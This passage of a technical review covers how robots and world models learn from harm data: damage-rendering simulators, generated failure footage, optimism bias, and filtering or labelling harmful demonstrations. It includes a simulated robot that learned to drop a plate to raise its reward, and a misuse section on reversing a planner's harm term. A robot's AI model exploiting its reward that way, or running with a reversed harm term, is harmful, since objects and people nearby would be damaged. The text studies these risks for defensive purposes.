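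This severely limits what an encoder can learn from the videos, because they contain no broken glass. Training a world model to predict the next frame of these videos could even make it worse, since it would learn that a glass dropped on a hard floor survives. Spills are a partial exception. OmniGibson shows water running onto a laptop, but the laptop looks the same afterwards.

The software can tint damaged objects red to warn a human operator. Anyone who records training video should turn this off, or a probe can score perfectly by detecting the colour red.

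A simulator's labels are more useful than its images. Because the simulator records the exact actions and forces, an engineer can start from one scene and produce two movements, one that pushes a plate just past its damage threshold and one that stops just short. Such pairs are hard to collect with a real robot. The engineer could use them to train the harm term in a planner's cost function to recognise movements that are too forceful. Balaji and colleagues also used the health values to train policies. The engineer would still need other footage to teach the encoder what damage looks like.

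OopsieVerse doesn't cover injury to people. Its task list in Balaji and colleagues names only objects and robots as things that can be damaged, and the threshold tables have no entry for a human body. An engineer could add a simulated person and use the force limits for human contact from ISO/TS 15066 as thresholds. This would label excessive force, but the simulation wouldn't show the person flinching, falling or being visibly injured.

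### Simulators that show things breaking

Some simulators render fracture. *SceneAgent* (2026) turns scans of real places and objects into simulated scenes, and its examples include ceramic jars that shatter and parchment that a pair of robot hands tears from a roll. To make a jar breakable, the software divides the jar's scanned surface into patches, makes each patch 4.5 mm thick, and joins neighbouring patches with bonds. A bond breaks permanently when the stress in the jar's wall exceeds the material's strength.

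These videos show what OopsieVerse leaves out, including the fall, the impact and the pieces. In one, a robot hand wiping a jar pushes it off its pedestal, an accident that a household robot might cause. In the other ceramic examples, the jars drop with no robot involved.

The jars look broken, but nobody has shown that they break under the conditions that would break real ones. A scan can't measure strength, so every jar has the same assumed values, such as a tensile strength of 6 megapascals. *SceneAgent* leaves validation against measured breaking forces to future work. The cracks can run only along the borders between patches, so the shards may also have the wrong shapes. Footage like this is probably good enough to teach an encoder to tell a broken jar from a whole one, but a world model trained on it might learn that a jar survives a fall that would break a real one, or the reverse.

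Two other simulators cover narrower cases. *BrickSim* (2026) detects when an assembly of interlocking toy bricks separates, which is usually a task failure rather than a harm event, since the bricks can be put back together. *BiAssemble* (2025) has robots reassemble broken objects, using a dataset of computed fractures called Breaking Bad. It could supply images of broken objects, but not of a robot breaking them. Neither simulates human injury, and the examples in *SceneAgent* don't either.

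### Guardian: failures derived from successful demonstrations

Another approach starts from recordings of successful tasks, which are plentiful. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of about 36,000 examples, roughly half of them failures, to train a vision-language model to detect robot errors. They altered the robot's actions in simulation, for instance by leaving the gripper open or closing it beside the object, and recorded what happened.

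For real recordings, they changed the written instruction rather than the robot's movements, because they judged image-editing models still physically unreliable. A video of a robot putting a carrot in a bowl, for example, might come with an instruction to put it on a plate. In other examples, they replaced the final image with the first one, so that the robot seemed to have achieved nothing. These methods produce correct labels with little effort, but they can't produce a picture of a broken bowl from a recording in which the bowl didn't break.

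They then tested the model on three sets of real images that were not in its training data. The scores are accuracies, averaged over planning and execution errors where a test set has both.

| Failure data used in training | RoboFail | UR5-Fail | RoboVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Simulated | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| From real recordings | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Both | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

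Training on simulated failures alone helped on one test set, made almost no difference on another and hurt on the third. Adding examples from real recordings improved the model on all three. Some of that improvement may come from having more data, since the combined training set had about 31,000 examples, compared with 18,000 in the simulated set and 13,000 in the real one. Even so, the result is a good reason not to train a harm detector on simulated damage alone.

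To detect execution errors, the model compares images from before and after each step. It could therefore detect a plate that was broken by the end of a step, but not a robot arm that hit someone during the step and then moved away.

### FailureGen: recorded failures in new scenes

In *FailureGen*, Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala (2026) generate new video of failures from a small number of real ones. Their two-armed robot picks up a reel of electronic components, passes it from one arm to the other and places it on a stack. They recorded 80 attempts, 35 of which included a missed pickup, a slip or a drop during the handover.

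The method takes the motion from a failed recording, called the donor, and the opening image from a successful one, called the host. A world model from NVIDIA's Cosmos family, fine-tuned on 66 of the 80 recordings, then generates a video of the host scene with the donor's motion. In one example, the robot in the donor recording drops a reel outside a bin, and the generated video shows a different, blue reel falling onto the table in the host scene.

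An automated labelling process found failures in 75 of 108 generated clips. Of these, 69 showed the intended kind of failure, and the other six showed a different kind and were labelled accordingly. Santhosh and colleagues then trained detectors with and without these 75 clips and tested them on a separate real recording session.

| Training data | Failures detected (of 36) | AP | Clean episodes with an alarm (of 41) |
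|---|---|---|---|
| Real, one normal moment per failure moment | 21 | 0.31 | 4 |
| Real, five normal moments per failure moment | 28 | 0.41 | 5 |
| Real and generated | 33 | 0.51 | 0 |

The improvement is promising because the generated clips required no new robot recordings. But changing the mix of real training examples helped more, adding seven detected failures compared with five from generated video. The paper reports a single result for each setting. If two equally good detectors disagreed on five failures, one of them would catch all five about 6% of the time, so the gain could be luck. The team also corrected some test labels after inspecting false alarms, which may have made the detectors look better than they are.

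A second experiment used three tasks from another dataset and two sizes of vision-language model. Adding generated clips raised accuracy in five of the six combinations and left the sixth unchanged. The largest gain, from 84% to 97%, was on a task involving putting a can in a drawer.

Santhosh and colleagues measured whether generated clips help a detector recognise drops, slips and misses. They didn't measure damage or run the transferred motions on a real robot to see whether the reel would have fallen. Without those runs, it is unclear why the labelling process found no usable failure in 33 candidates. Some of those motions may have been harmless in the new scene, or the world model may have wrongly shown the robot succeeding.

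### WorldLine: collecting failures on purpose

*WorldLine* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a video generator to predict the results of robot actions, first on more than 10,000 hours of robot video without action data, then on over 2,000 hours with it. The second stage included about 200 hours of deliberately collected failures, such as missed grasps, slipping objects and unintended collisions. The recordings had no labels for success or failure, so the generator had to learn what follows a bad movement from the video alone.

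To find out what the failures contributed, the team also trained a version on successes only. They used each version to choose among 32 proposed movements in simulated tasks, with a vision-language model judging the predicted videos. The proposals came from two robot policies.

| Generator | Task success, π0.5 policy | Task success, LingBot-VLA policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy acts directly) | 59% | 41% |
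| Trained on successes only | 77% | 52% |
| Trained on successes and failures | 78% | 62% |

The failures made almost no difference with one policy and added about 11 percentage points with the other. Zheng and colleagues suggest that failure data change how well the generator ranks particular proposals, which would explain why the benefit depends on the policy. A robot maker would therefore have to repeat the comparison with its own policy.

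The generator still predicted failed attempts less accurately than successful ones. On held-out recordings, the overlap between the robot's predicted and real outlines was 0.65 for successes and 0.47 for failures, where 1 is a perfect match. That score covers only the robot, so it doesn't measure whether a dropped object landed in the right place or broke. The team reported no separate results for the collisions and didn't measure damage.

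### Waymo's generated road events

The most ambitious use of generated rare events is in driverless cars. Waymo (2026) built its world model on Genie 3, a general video world model from Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar readings (distances measured by laser) as well as camera images. Engineers can change a scene with written instructions, rearrange the traffic, or replay a recorded drive with different steering and braking. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded.

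Its published examples include a tornado, a flooded street, an elephant, a truck facing the wrong way and a car carrying loosely stacked furniture. Most of these are hazards rather than harm events. In one scene, the vehicle ahead drives into tree branches, but none of the listed scenes shows a car hitting a person.

Waymo gives no figures for how accurate the simulations are. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* also notes the lack of benchmark results and independent evaluations. Google DeepMind (2025) listed interactions between several independent agents among Genie 3's unsolved problems, and most traffic accidents are such interactions. A newer version, described in Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, may handle them better. Waymo's examples so far show that a generator can produce scenes its users' cameras never recorded, but not that a generated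 skid ends where a real one would.

### Can a generator show harm it has not learned?

Using a video generator to fill a gap in the data looks circular. If the generator was trained on recordings that contain almost no harm, any harm it generates is a guess, and a robot's model trained on the clips will learn that guess. The generator may also fail to produce harm at all, because the robot succeeds in nearly all of the recordings it was trained on.

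Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, give a precise version of this problem. Suppose that for each starting scene $x$, the data contain only one action $\pi(x)$, the careful one. For any model $f(x,a)$ that predicts the outcome from the scene and the action, define

$$h(x) = f(x, \pi(x)).$$

This second model ignores the action it is given, yet it fits the data exactly as well as the first. A model can therefore fit the data without learning what a careless action would do. A real network might still infer this from similar scenes, so the error is possible but not inevitable.

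Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) found this error across the 12 model configurations they tested in *MiraBench*. They call it optimism bias and measure it as the share of actions that should fail but that a model shows succeeding. They attribute it to datasets dominated by successful demonstrations.

One reply to the circularity objection, made by Waymo, is that broad video pretraining fills the gap. This is convincing for appearance, since internet video contains plenty of elephants and at least some breaking glass, but much weaker for the link between an action and its result. In a pilot study, Yang and colleagues had people judge videos from two robot world models and two general video generators, Wan2.1 and Happy Horse. In the results table, the general generators had higher rates of optimism bias (50% and 36%) than the robot models (15% and 23%). The paper's text contradicts the table,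 giving 62% for Happy Horse and describing Wan2.1's rate as low. With either figure, Happy Horse often showed a success that should not have happened, although the judges found 97% of its videos physically plausible.

A test by Xu and colleagues counts against the other reply, that a few real failures are enough. They used a robot arm that moved a cup and a world model called Ctrl-World, which had been trained on DROID, including about 60 hours of failures by Zheng and colleagues' count. After further training on successful demonstrations in the new scene, the model's predictions looked more like success than failure for 65 of 71 movements that had failed on the real robot. The failures from other laboratories were evidently not enough, although the final round of training on successes may have weakened what the model had learned from them.

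To repair the model, Xu and colleagues took successful demonstrations, altered the movement partway through, for example by releasing the cup early, and ran the altered version on the robot. The recordings therefore showed good and bad actions from the same starting point, with real outcomes. They trained the model on 90 of these failures, 24 altered movements that still succeeded and 31 ordinary successes. To score a prediction, they compared its final image with recorded images of success and failure:

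$$s(a) = d(\hat z(a), z^-) - d(\hat z(a), z^+)$$

Here $\hat z(a)$ is the embedding of the predicted image, $z^-$ and $z^+$ are those of the recorded failure and success, and $d$ is the distance between two embeddings. A positive score means that the prediction looks more like the success than the failure. Of 30 failing movements kept out of training, 27 had positive scores with a model trained only on successes, and 10 did with the repaired model. In the first half of the test, the scores for successful movements hardly changed, so the repaired model had not simply shifted toward predicting failure for all movements.

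Three people judged the predictions from that half and found no false successes among the repaired model's 15 videos, while the automatic score counted six. They also found fewer than the score did for the model before the repair, so the score overcounts false successes but correctly shows that they fell after the repair.

The kind of failure data mattered too. In simulation, Xu and colleagues compared training on 140 altered demonstrations that failed with training on 140 failures from a robot policy acting on its own. The model rated successful actions higher than failing ones by 0.124, out of a maximum of 1, after training on the altered demonstrations, and by 0.014 after training on the policy's failures. The test movements were also altered demonstrations, which gave the first method an advantage, but the difference is large.

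So a modest number of real failures can correct a generator, at least for one cup in one scene, but the correction may not carry over to other objects. The cup correction had almost no effect on a task with a cube, whereas a correction made for the cube did help. If each kind of fragile object needed 90 failures of its own, a kitchen with 50 kinds would require 4,500. The failures in these experiments were slips and early releases, so nobody has yet tested whether the method teaches a model when a cup will break.

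The circularity objection is therefore strongest for world models, which must learn what a particular movement will cause. An encoder learns from video without actions, and a generator trained on internet video might produce convincing training clips of a broken cup in many new kitchens. Injuries are harder to generate convincingly, even for training an encoder, because video platforms remove the worst footage and developers have reasons to filter out more.

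### Checks before training on simulated or generated harm

Anyone planning to use such footage can test for most of its weaknesses first. The first three checks below need some real recordings of harm, which is another reason to keep a small collection of such recordings out of training.

| Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Give the generator the first frame and the actions from real harm events, then compare its videos with the recordings | The glass survives in the video but broke in reality |
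| Do the same with matching safe movements | The generator now shows harm everywhere |
| Swap the actions within each pair | The outcome follows the scene instead of the action |
| Time the falls and count the objects | A glass takes a second to drop from a table, or shards vanish |
| Have people label what each clip shows, without telling them what it was meant to show | Many clips show a different event, or none |
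| Double and halve a simulator's damage thresholds | The safest policy changes when the thresholds do |

The second check is easy to forget, but it is needed because a generator that always shows a broken glass would pass the first. In simulation, the repair by Xu and colleagues cut optimism bias on their main set of tasks from 80% to 30%, but the share of successful movements that the model predicted would fail rose from 31% to 38%.

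A small number of replays leaves a generator's error rate uncertain. If it gets all 30 harm events right, its true error rate could still be about 10%, by the rule of three. The replays should also cover each kind of harm separately.

The timing check works poorly at low frame rates. FailureGen's videos run at five frames a second, so a glass's 0.39-second fall from a table would span only one or two frames. The check could catch a glass that floats, but not one that falls slightly too slowly.

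A simulator's breakage thresholds are easier to correct than a video generator's learned behavior. Someone could drop 20 cheap glasses from several heights onto the real kitchen floor, record which ones break, and adjust the threshold until the simulated glasses break at about the same heights. This would calibrate only the threshold for impacts, so squeezing would need a separate test.

The harmful and harmless footage should come from the same source, as with the clips for a frozen probe. Otherwise, a detector may learn to recognise generated video instead of harm. For every generated clip of a glass breaking, the engineer should generate one in which a similar glass stays intact.

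An encoder should be tested on footage that it was not used to make. WorldLine's training pushes its internal features towards patterns that a frozen V-JEPA 2 extracts from real video, so WorldLine's clips may also lack details that V-JEPA 2 fails to capture. Testing V-JEPA 2 on those clips could miss these failures.

The final test should use only real harm and exclude any scene that served as a donor or host. It should compare at least three versions of the detector or world model: one trained on the real data alone, one with generated harm added, and one with the same amount of generated harmless video added. If the second and third improve equally over the first, the benefit came from extra video of the scene rather than the harm in it. Training each version several times would show whether a gain like FailureGen's five extra detections is larger than the variation between runs.

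## Using harm data without teaching a robot to cause harm

An engineer with footage of breaking plates still has to decide which parts of the robot to train on it, because the same footage can train a network to recognise, predict, avoid or repeat an accident.

### What each component learns from a harm recording

Suppose a video shows a gripper pulling a plate out of a rack too hard and cracking it on the worktop. V-JEPA 2's encoder can learn from the video what a cracked plate looks like, but the encoder has no output that could move an arm.

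When a recording shows a hard pull cracking a plate, an action-conditioned world model takes the pull as input and learns to predict the crack. Its training objective scores only the accuracy of the prediction, whether the plate cracks or stays whole, so the recording improves the model's forecasts without making the robot prefer either result. A cost function or safety filter also needs the crack to be labeled "harm" so that it can learn to give the cracked plate a bad score.

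Imitation learning uses the recording differently. In its simplest form, training maximises

$$\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t),$$

where $o_t$ is what the robot observes at step $t$, $a_t$ is the recorded action and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy. The hard pull is now the correct answer, and the formula has no term for what happened to the plate. A policy that copied its data perfectly would pull plates too hard exactly as often as the operators did.

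A policy can cause damage more often than the demonstrations it learned from. Balaji and colleagues trained a simulated robot to move a glass of water by copying 25 safe and 25 unsafe demonstrations. The robot moved the glass every time but avoided damage in only 20% of attempts. The policy generated movements by adding random variation to a single average, so it may have blended safe and unsafe paths.

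| Component | What the recording teaches | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | What damage looks like | Learning to recognise the setting instead |
| World model | Which movements cause damage | Predicting damage everywhere, if safe examples are scarce |
| Cost or safety filter | To score damage as bad | Wrong labels |
| Imitation policy | To make the movement that caused the damage | Repeating it |

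A robot can therefore learn how harm comes about without learning to cause it, provided the component that learns about harm is separate from the one that chooses actions. Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, a largely shared network that takes images and instructions and outputs movements. Engineers can still train such a network to describe or recognise a cracked plate, but if they also train it to reproduce the actions in the recording, it learns the pull that cracked the plate. The same applies to a robot that generates a video of a task and then copies the movement in it, because the video generator is part of the policy.

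### Filtering out damage before imitation

The simplest precaution is to remove harmful demonstrations before training the policy. Balaji and colleagues tested this in OopsieVerse on five tasks: shelving a cereal box, lifting an egg, adding firewood to a fire, pouring water and wiping a counter. Operators recorded half of the demonstrations with a live display of each object's health, the simulator's running damage score, and half without it. The team then trained policies on five versions of the data:

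- all the demonstrations
- only those recorded with the display
- only those recorded without it
- all except episodes in which any object's health fell below 95 out of 100
- all except individual moments that led to too much damage within the next eight steps

In the counter-wiping task, the policy trained on all the data finished every attempt, but only 35% of attempts were free of significant damage. The main hazard in this task is the robot pressing too hard and damaging itself. Across the five tasks, the display and both filters substantially raised the share of safe completions, with little loss in overall completion.

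Filtering whole episodes also changed how the robot did the task. The policy trained on filtered episodes mostly put the cereal box at the end of the shelf with no fragile objects, while the policy trained without the display often pushed the box against them. The policies received maps showing which object was where, so the experiment doesn't test whether a robot could recognise fragile things in ordinary camera images.

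Filtering out a whole episode also discards the good work before an accident, while filtering out single moments keeps that work but can miss the cause of the damage. If a robot acts 20 times a second, an eight-step window covers 0.4 seconds, about as long as a glass takes to fall from a table. The filter would remove the fall but could keep the careless push that started it. A longer window would remove more causes but also more harmless movements.

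With real recordings, a harm detector or a person would have to supply the labels that a simulator provides automatically. False alarms matter less here than in a working robot, since losing a few harmless demonstrations does little damage. Missed harm matters more because it stays in the training data. If 10% of episodes were harmful, and a detector removed 80% of those and 5% of the harmless ones, about 2% of the remaining episodes would be harmful.

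### The test on a real arm

Balaji and colleagues then moved policies from the simulator to a real robot arm for two of the tasks, shelving the cereal box and pouring water. They tested each method ten times on each task. Unsafe behaviour included toppling a fragile object and spilling water on a laptop.

| Training data | Completed | Completed safely | Unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded without the health display | 70% | 5% | 75% |
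| Filtered by episode | 75% | 65% | 15% |

Unsafe behaviour fell by 60 percentage points, from 15 trials to three. The paper reports this as a 60% reduction, but it is an 80% reduction relative to the starting rate. With so few trials, the true difference could be from about 30 to 77 points, though even the low end would be a large improvement. The robot completed about as many tasks as before.

It is less clear how much of the improvement came from filtering. According to the paper, the comparison policy was trained only on demonstrations recorded without the display. The filtered set also drew on demonstrations recorded with it, so some of the benefit may come from more careful operators. On the project's web page, however, Balaji and colleagues say the comparison policy was trained on all the data, which would make the test fairer.

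The experiment shows that safer behaviour can carry over from simulation to a real arm. Both policies received the objects' positions directly instead of working them out from camera images, so the experiment did not test whether the robot would recognise the laptop in a cluttered kitchen.

### Penalising damage in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can use harmful attempts directly, because a bad outcome lowers the score of the actions that led to it. Balaji and colleagues subtracted the simulator's damage from the reward for doing the task:

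$$r = R_{\text{task}} - w\,(d_{\text{mech}} + d_{\text{therm}} + d_{\text{fluid}})$$

The three damage terms cover force, temperature and liquid, and $w$ sets how much damage counts against progress.

| Simulated task | Starting point | Safe completion without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelve a cereal box | Policy trained by imitation | 13% | 33% |
| Move a glass of water | Policy trained by imitation | 20% | 100% |
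| Place a plate | No training | Almost 0% | Over 80% |

The penalty was necessary in the plate task because the reward increased as the plate got closer to its target. Without the penalty, the robot learned to drop the plate, since that was the quickest way to lower it.

The method with the smallest gain left the cereal-box policy's weights unchanged. It adjusted only the random numbers from which the policy generates each movement, so it could make the policy's existing safer behaviours more frequent but probably couldn't add new ones. For the glass of water, further training changed the policy itself.

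These policies learned by causing damage during 30,000 to 520,000 steps of simulated practice. Practicing this way would be too expensive with real plates and unacceptable with people. The simulator used the same hand-set damage formula for the penalty and the safety score, so a policy could score well by exploiting an error in the formula. On a real robot, the penalty would have to come from sensors or a learned reward model, and the reward models that Tian and colleagues tested often failed to detect harm.

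### Marking bad episodes instead of deleting them

Filtering also has a drawback, because a policy trained only on smooth attempts may respond badly when something starts to slip. Outcome-conditioned training keeps the bad episodes but gives the policy an extra input indicating how well each action turned out. During deployment, the engineer always sets that input to "good".

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, describe a large test of this idea at the robotics company Physical Intelligence. They first trained a value function $V$, a network that estimates how close the robot is to success. They then scored each action by its advantage, which measures how much better the next $N$ steps went than the value function expected:

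$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Each training example included the text "Advantage: positive" if the advantage was above a threshold, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. A human operator's corrections to the robot's actions always counted as positive. Within a single near miss, the careless movement can therefore be labeled negative and the catch that follows positive.

The policy learned to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. Training on the robot's own attempts and on human corrections more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, both for making espresso and for folding varied clothes. In another test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, which its earlier policy often got wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no human corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time.

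On a simpler laundry task, Amin and colleagues compared marking bad actions with giving them less weight in training, using the same data. The robot trained with the second method had a reasonable success rate but worked much more slowly. Keeping and marking the bad actions seems to have helped speed more than reliability in this comparison.

None of these results measures damage. Spilling the coffee and running out of time both counted as failures, and the reward did not distinguish between them. It also deducted one point for every step, so a rough movement that chipped a cup but saved five steps could earn a positive label. To use the method to reduce harm, an engineer would have to penalize damage heavily enough to outweigh any time saved. The labels would also need to be accurate, because the robot would learn to copy harmful actions marked positive.

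Marking failures doesn't always work, either. In *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested a reward-conditioned version of π0, an earlier policy from Physical Intelligence. Adding marked failures lowered its average success rate from 48% to 30% on inserting plugs and from 68% to 51% on packing a drawer. One possible reason is that they had only 450 demonstrations of inserting plugs and 240 of packing a drawer, while Amin and colleagues had already trained their policy with advantage labels on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations.

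### Letting only the planner learn from failures

Park and colleagues' own system, VINE, keeps failures away from the part that moves the arm. A high-level planner proposes sequences of steps, such as pushing a box aside before putting an item in a drawer, and predicts the scene after each one. It learns from both successes and failures to estimate

$$V(n) = \Pr(\text{reaching the goal before a failure} \mid n),$$

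where $n$ describes a scene. The planner chooses the sequence with the best estimate, and a separate policy trained only on successful demonstrations carries it out.

| Simulated task | π0, successes only | VINE's planner without failure data | Full VINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert plugs | 48% | 50% | 61% |
| Pack a drawer | 68% | 66% | 75% |

The gains over the version without failure data were larger in unfamiliar layouts, at 13 percentage points for the plugs and 15 for the drawer. But that version also ranked its plans differently, by the planner's confidence in its proposals instead of by an estimate of success. So the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the failure data from that of the new ranking method.

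On a real arm, VINE beat π0 on all four combinations of task and object colour, for example by 55% to 30% with an unfamiliar towel. That test did not include a version of VINE without failure data.

This design suits harm data well because the failures affect only which plan the robot chooses. However, Park and colleagues note that a controller trained only on successes has limited ability to correct itself after a disturbance, which matters when it handles fragile objects. Their scene descriptions also leave out contact and exact geometry, so the planner could learn that pushing a box aside usually works without learning how hard a push will break what is behind it.

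A robot would probably do best if its world model and its planner's value estimate learned from complete accidents, while its policy copied successful attempts and the recovery parts of near misses. None of these studies tested that combination on breakage.

### Preferences and separate failure sets

Preference training uses pairs of attempts and makes the policy more likely to imitate the better one. It needs no exact damage score, so it is attractive for harms that people can judge but not measure. However, the better attempt can still cause harm. If one attempt shatters a glass and the other only chips it, training on that pair makes the policy more likely to chip the glass.

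In text datasets, the response marked as safer can still be unsafe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) examined a dataset in which annotators had marked the safer of two responses, and an automated check classified 82% of the preferred responses as unsafe. Only 16% of the pairs had a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one. Robot evaluators could avoid much of this problem by recording both which attempt they preferred and whether each attempt caused harm.

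Another option is to publish failures as a separate dataset. *Forge failure v1* contains 51 failed attempts at inserting a peg, meshing gears and threading a nut. Its makers released them separately from the successes so that nobody would accidentally train a policy to copy them, but people building failure detectors could still use them. The files have no column marking success because every episode failed, so anyone who merges the two datasets has to add one to tell failures from successes.

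The dataset also includes force readings, which clearly show a jammed part even when the video looks normal. But 51 failures from highly skilled policies are not a representative sample of what goes wrong, a limitation noted in the dataset's description. They are also task failures rather than harm events.

### What language models suggest about harmful data

Researchers have studied harmful pretraining data much more thoroughly in language models than in robots. Removing harmful material worked well in one case and adding it helped in another, so their results seem to conflict at first.

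In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats before training 6.9-billion-parameter models. The strong filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. The resulting models knew little about the topic, performed as well on unrelated tests as models trained on unfiltered data, and resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the knowledge. They could still use dangerous information if the prompt contained it.

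Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, instead added posts from the forum 4chan to clean web text. They then tried to reduce toxicity by "steering", which shifts the network's internal activity away from patterns associated with toxic text. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts.

| Training data | Steering | ToxiGen | Real Toxicity Prompts |
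|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41 | 31 |
| 10% toxic | None | 50 | 46 |
| Clean | Weak | 36 | 25 |
| 10% toxic | Weak | 16 | 20 |

Training on toxic data made the model more toxic before steering but made that toxicity easier to remove. With weak steering, the models trained with and without toxic data predicted ordinary text about equally well. Stronger steering lowered toxicity further but did more damage to the model trained on toxic data. With steering, toxicity rose again when toxic posts made up more than 10% of the data.

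Li and colleagues also trained small classifiers on the models' internal activity, like the frozen probes used on video encoders. The classifiers' average accuracy at recognising toxic text was about one percentage point higher for a model trained with 25% toxic data than for one trained only on clean text. This fits the idea that exposure helps a network represent what it should avoid, although the gain was small.

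O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering suits precise knowledge from a small part of the data, such as laboratory methods, but not general tendencies such as rudeness. Household harm doesn't fit neatly into either category. It involves knowledge, such as the fact that glass breaks when it hits a stone floor, but this knowledge is common, and a robot needs it to be careful. Filtering it out would make the robot more dangerous in ordinary use.

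The comparison between language models and robots is weakest for the robot's encoder. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text and then produces text itself, so every toxic sentence in its training data is also a demonstration. An encoder that outputs no actions does not learn to break plates from a video of one breaking. A robot with separate components might therefore gain the better representation without the worse behaviour. A vision-language-action model that also copies the recorded movements is much more like a language model in this respect.

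*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) offers a closer parallel to near misses, since it added documents in which an AI system considers a harmful action and then chooses a better one. It notes that a model trained only on filtered data probably knows little about such situations, and suggests combining more of these positive examples with selective filtering and added context for harmful examples. For a robot, this would mean more recordings of recoveries, with clear labels on the damage. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that language models benefited from safety interventions introduced at the start of pretraining or a fifth of the way through. The effect of early exposure on video encoders remains untested.

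Image generators are the closest visual comparison. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), the share of unsafe output rose with the share of unsafe training images. With no unsafe images in the training data, it was still 9.6% and 23.1% in two versions of the test, apparently because the models could combine harmless elements into unsafe pictures. Further training on only safe images raised the unsafe rate in every condition. Removing accidents from a robot's video data would therefore not reliably stop a generator from depicting them. Later training could also change a robot's behavior, even if its pretraining data were well chosen.

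### Deliberate misuse

Someone could change a planner that subtracts points for predicted harm so that it adds them instead. The encoder and world model would work as before, but the robot would use their forecasts to find damaging actions rather than avoid them. An outcome-conditioned policy has a similar weakness, since someone could set its outcome input to "bad".

Harm data would add very little to a person's ability to cause most household damage with a robot. Dropping a plate takes no skill, and anyone who can change a robot's cost function can probably also command its arm directly. Someone could also give V-JEPA 2's planner a picture of a broken plate as its goal, without using a harm term. Training the world model on accidents might help the planner reach that goal, but the improvement would hardly matter for a plate on the edge of a table.

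Harm prediction could matter more when damage requires careful planning, when one software change reaches thousands of robots, or when the target is a person. These cases justify some precautions, but which ones are right depends on what a company restricts.

A manufacturer can easily restrict changes to the cost function by stopping ordinary users from reversing or removing the harm term, requiring authorisation for software updates, and keeping a record of changes. These measures wouldn't stop someone who has the model's weights and writes a new planner. Speed and force limits in a separate controller would still protect people in that case, as long as that person couldn't disable the controller too. They would also help when the harm model is wrong.

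Restricting the weights prevents copying more effectively but hinders outside research more. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who downloads an open model can modify it, and developers can't recall copies. But outside researchers need access to the weights to run frozen probes and replay recorded actions. Supervised access would let them do some of this without a public release, although it would exclude many smaller laboratories.

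Restricting data on broken objects would achieve less than restricting other harm data. Robin Lab's *Quickstart*, the guide to OopsieVerse's files, already tells users how to download safe and unsafe demonstrations. These recordings can help people build harm detectors and filters, and someone who wants to break objects would learn almost nothing from them. Recordings of injuries need tighter control, mainly because the people in them have a right to privacy.

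*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests a compromise for language models, in which a developer leaves sensitive material out of pretraining and trains it back in later. Adding the material back takes fairly few resources for the developer but still takes many for an attacker. A robot company could similarly publish a world model trained without injury recordings and use those recordings to train only the version in its own robots. But anyone who built a robot on the public version would then be using a model that has learned less about how people get hurt.
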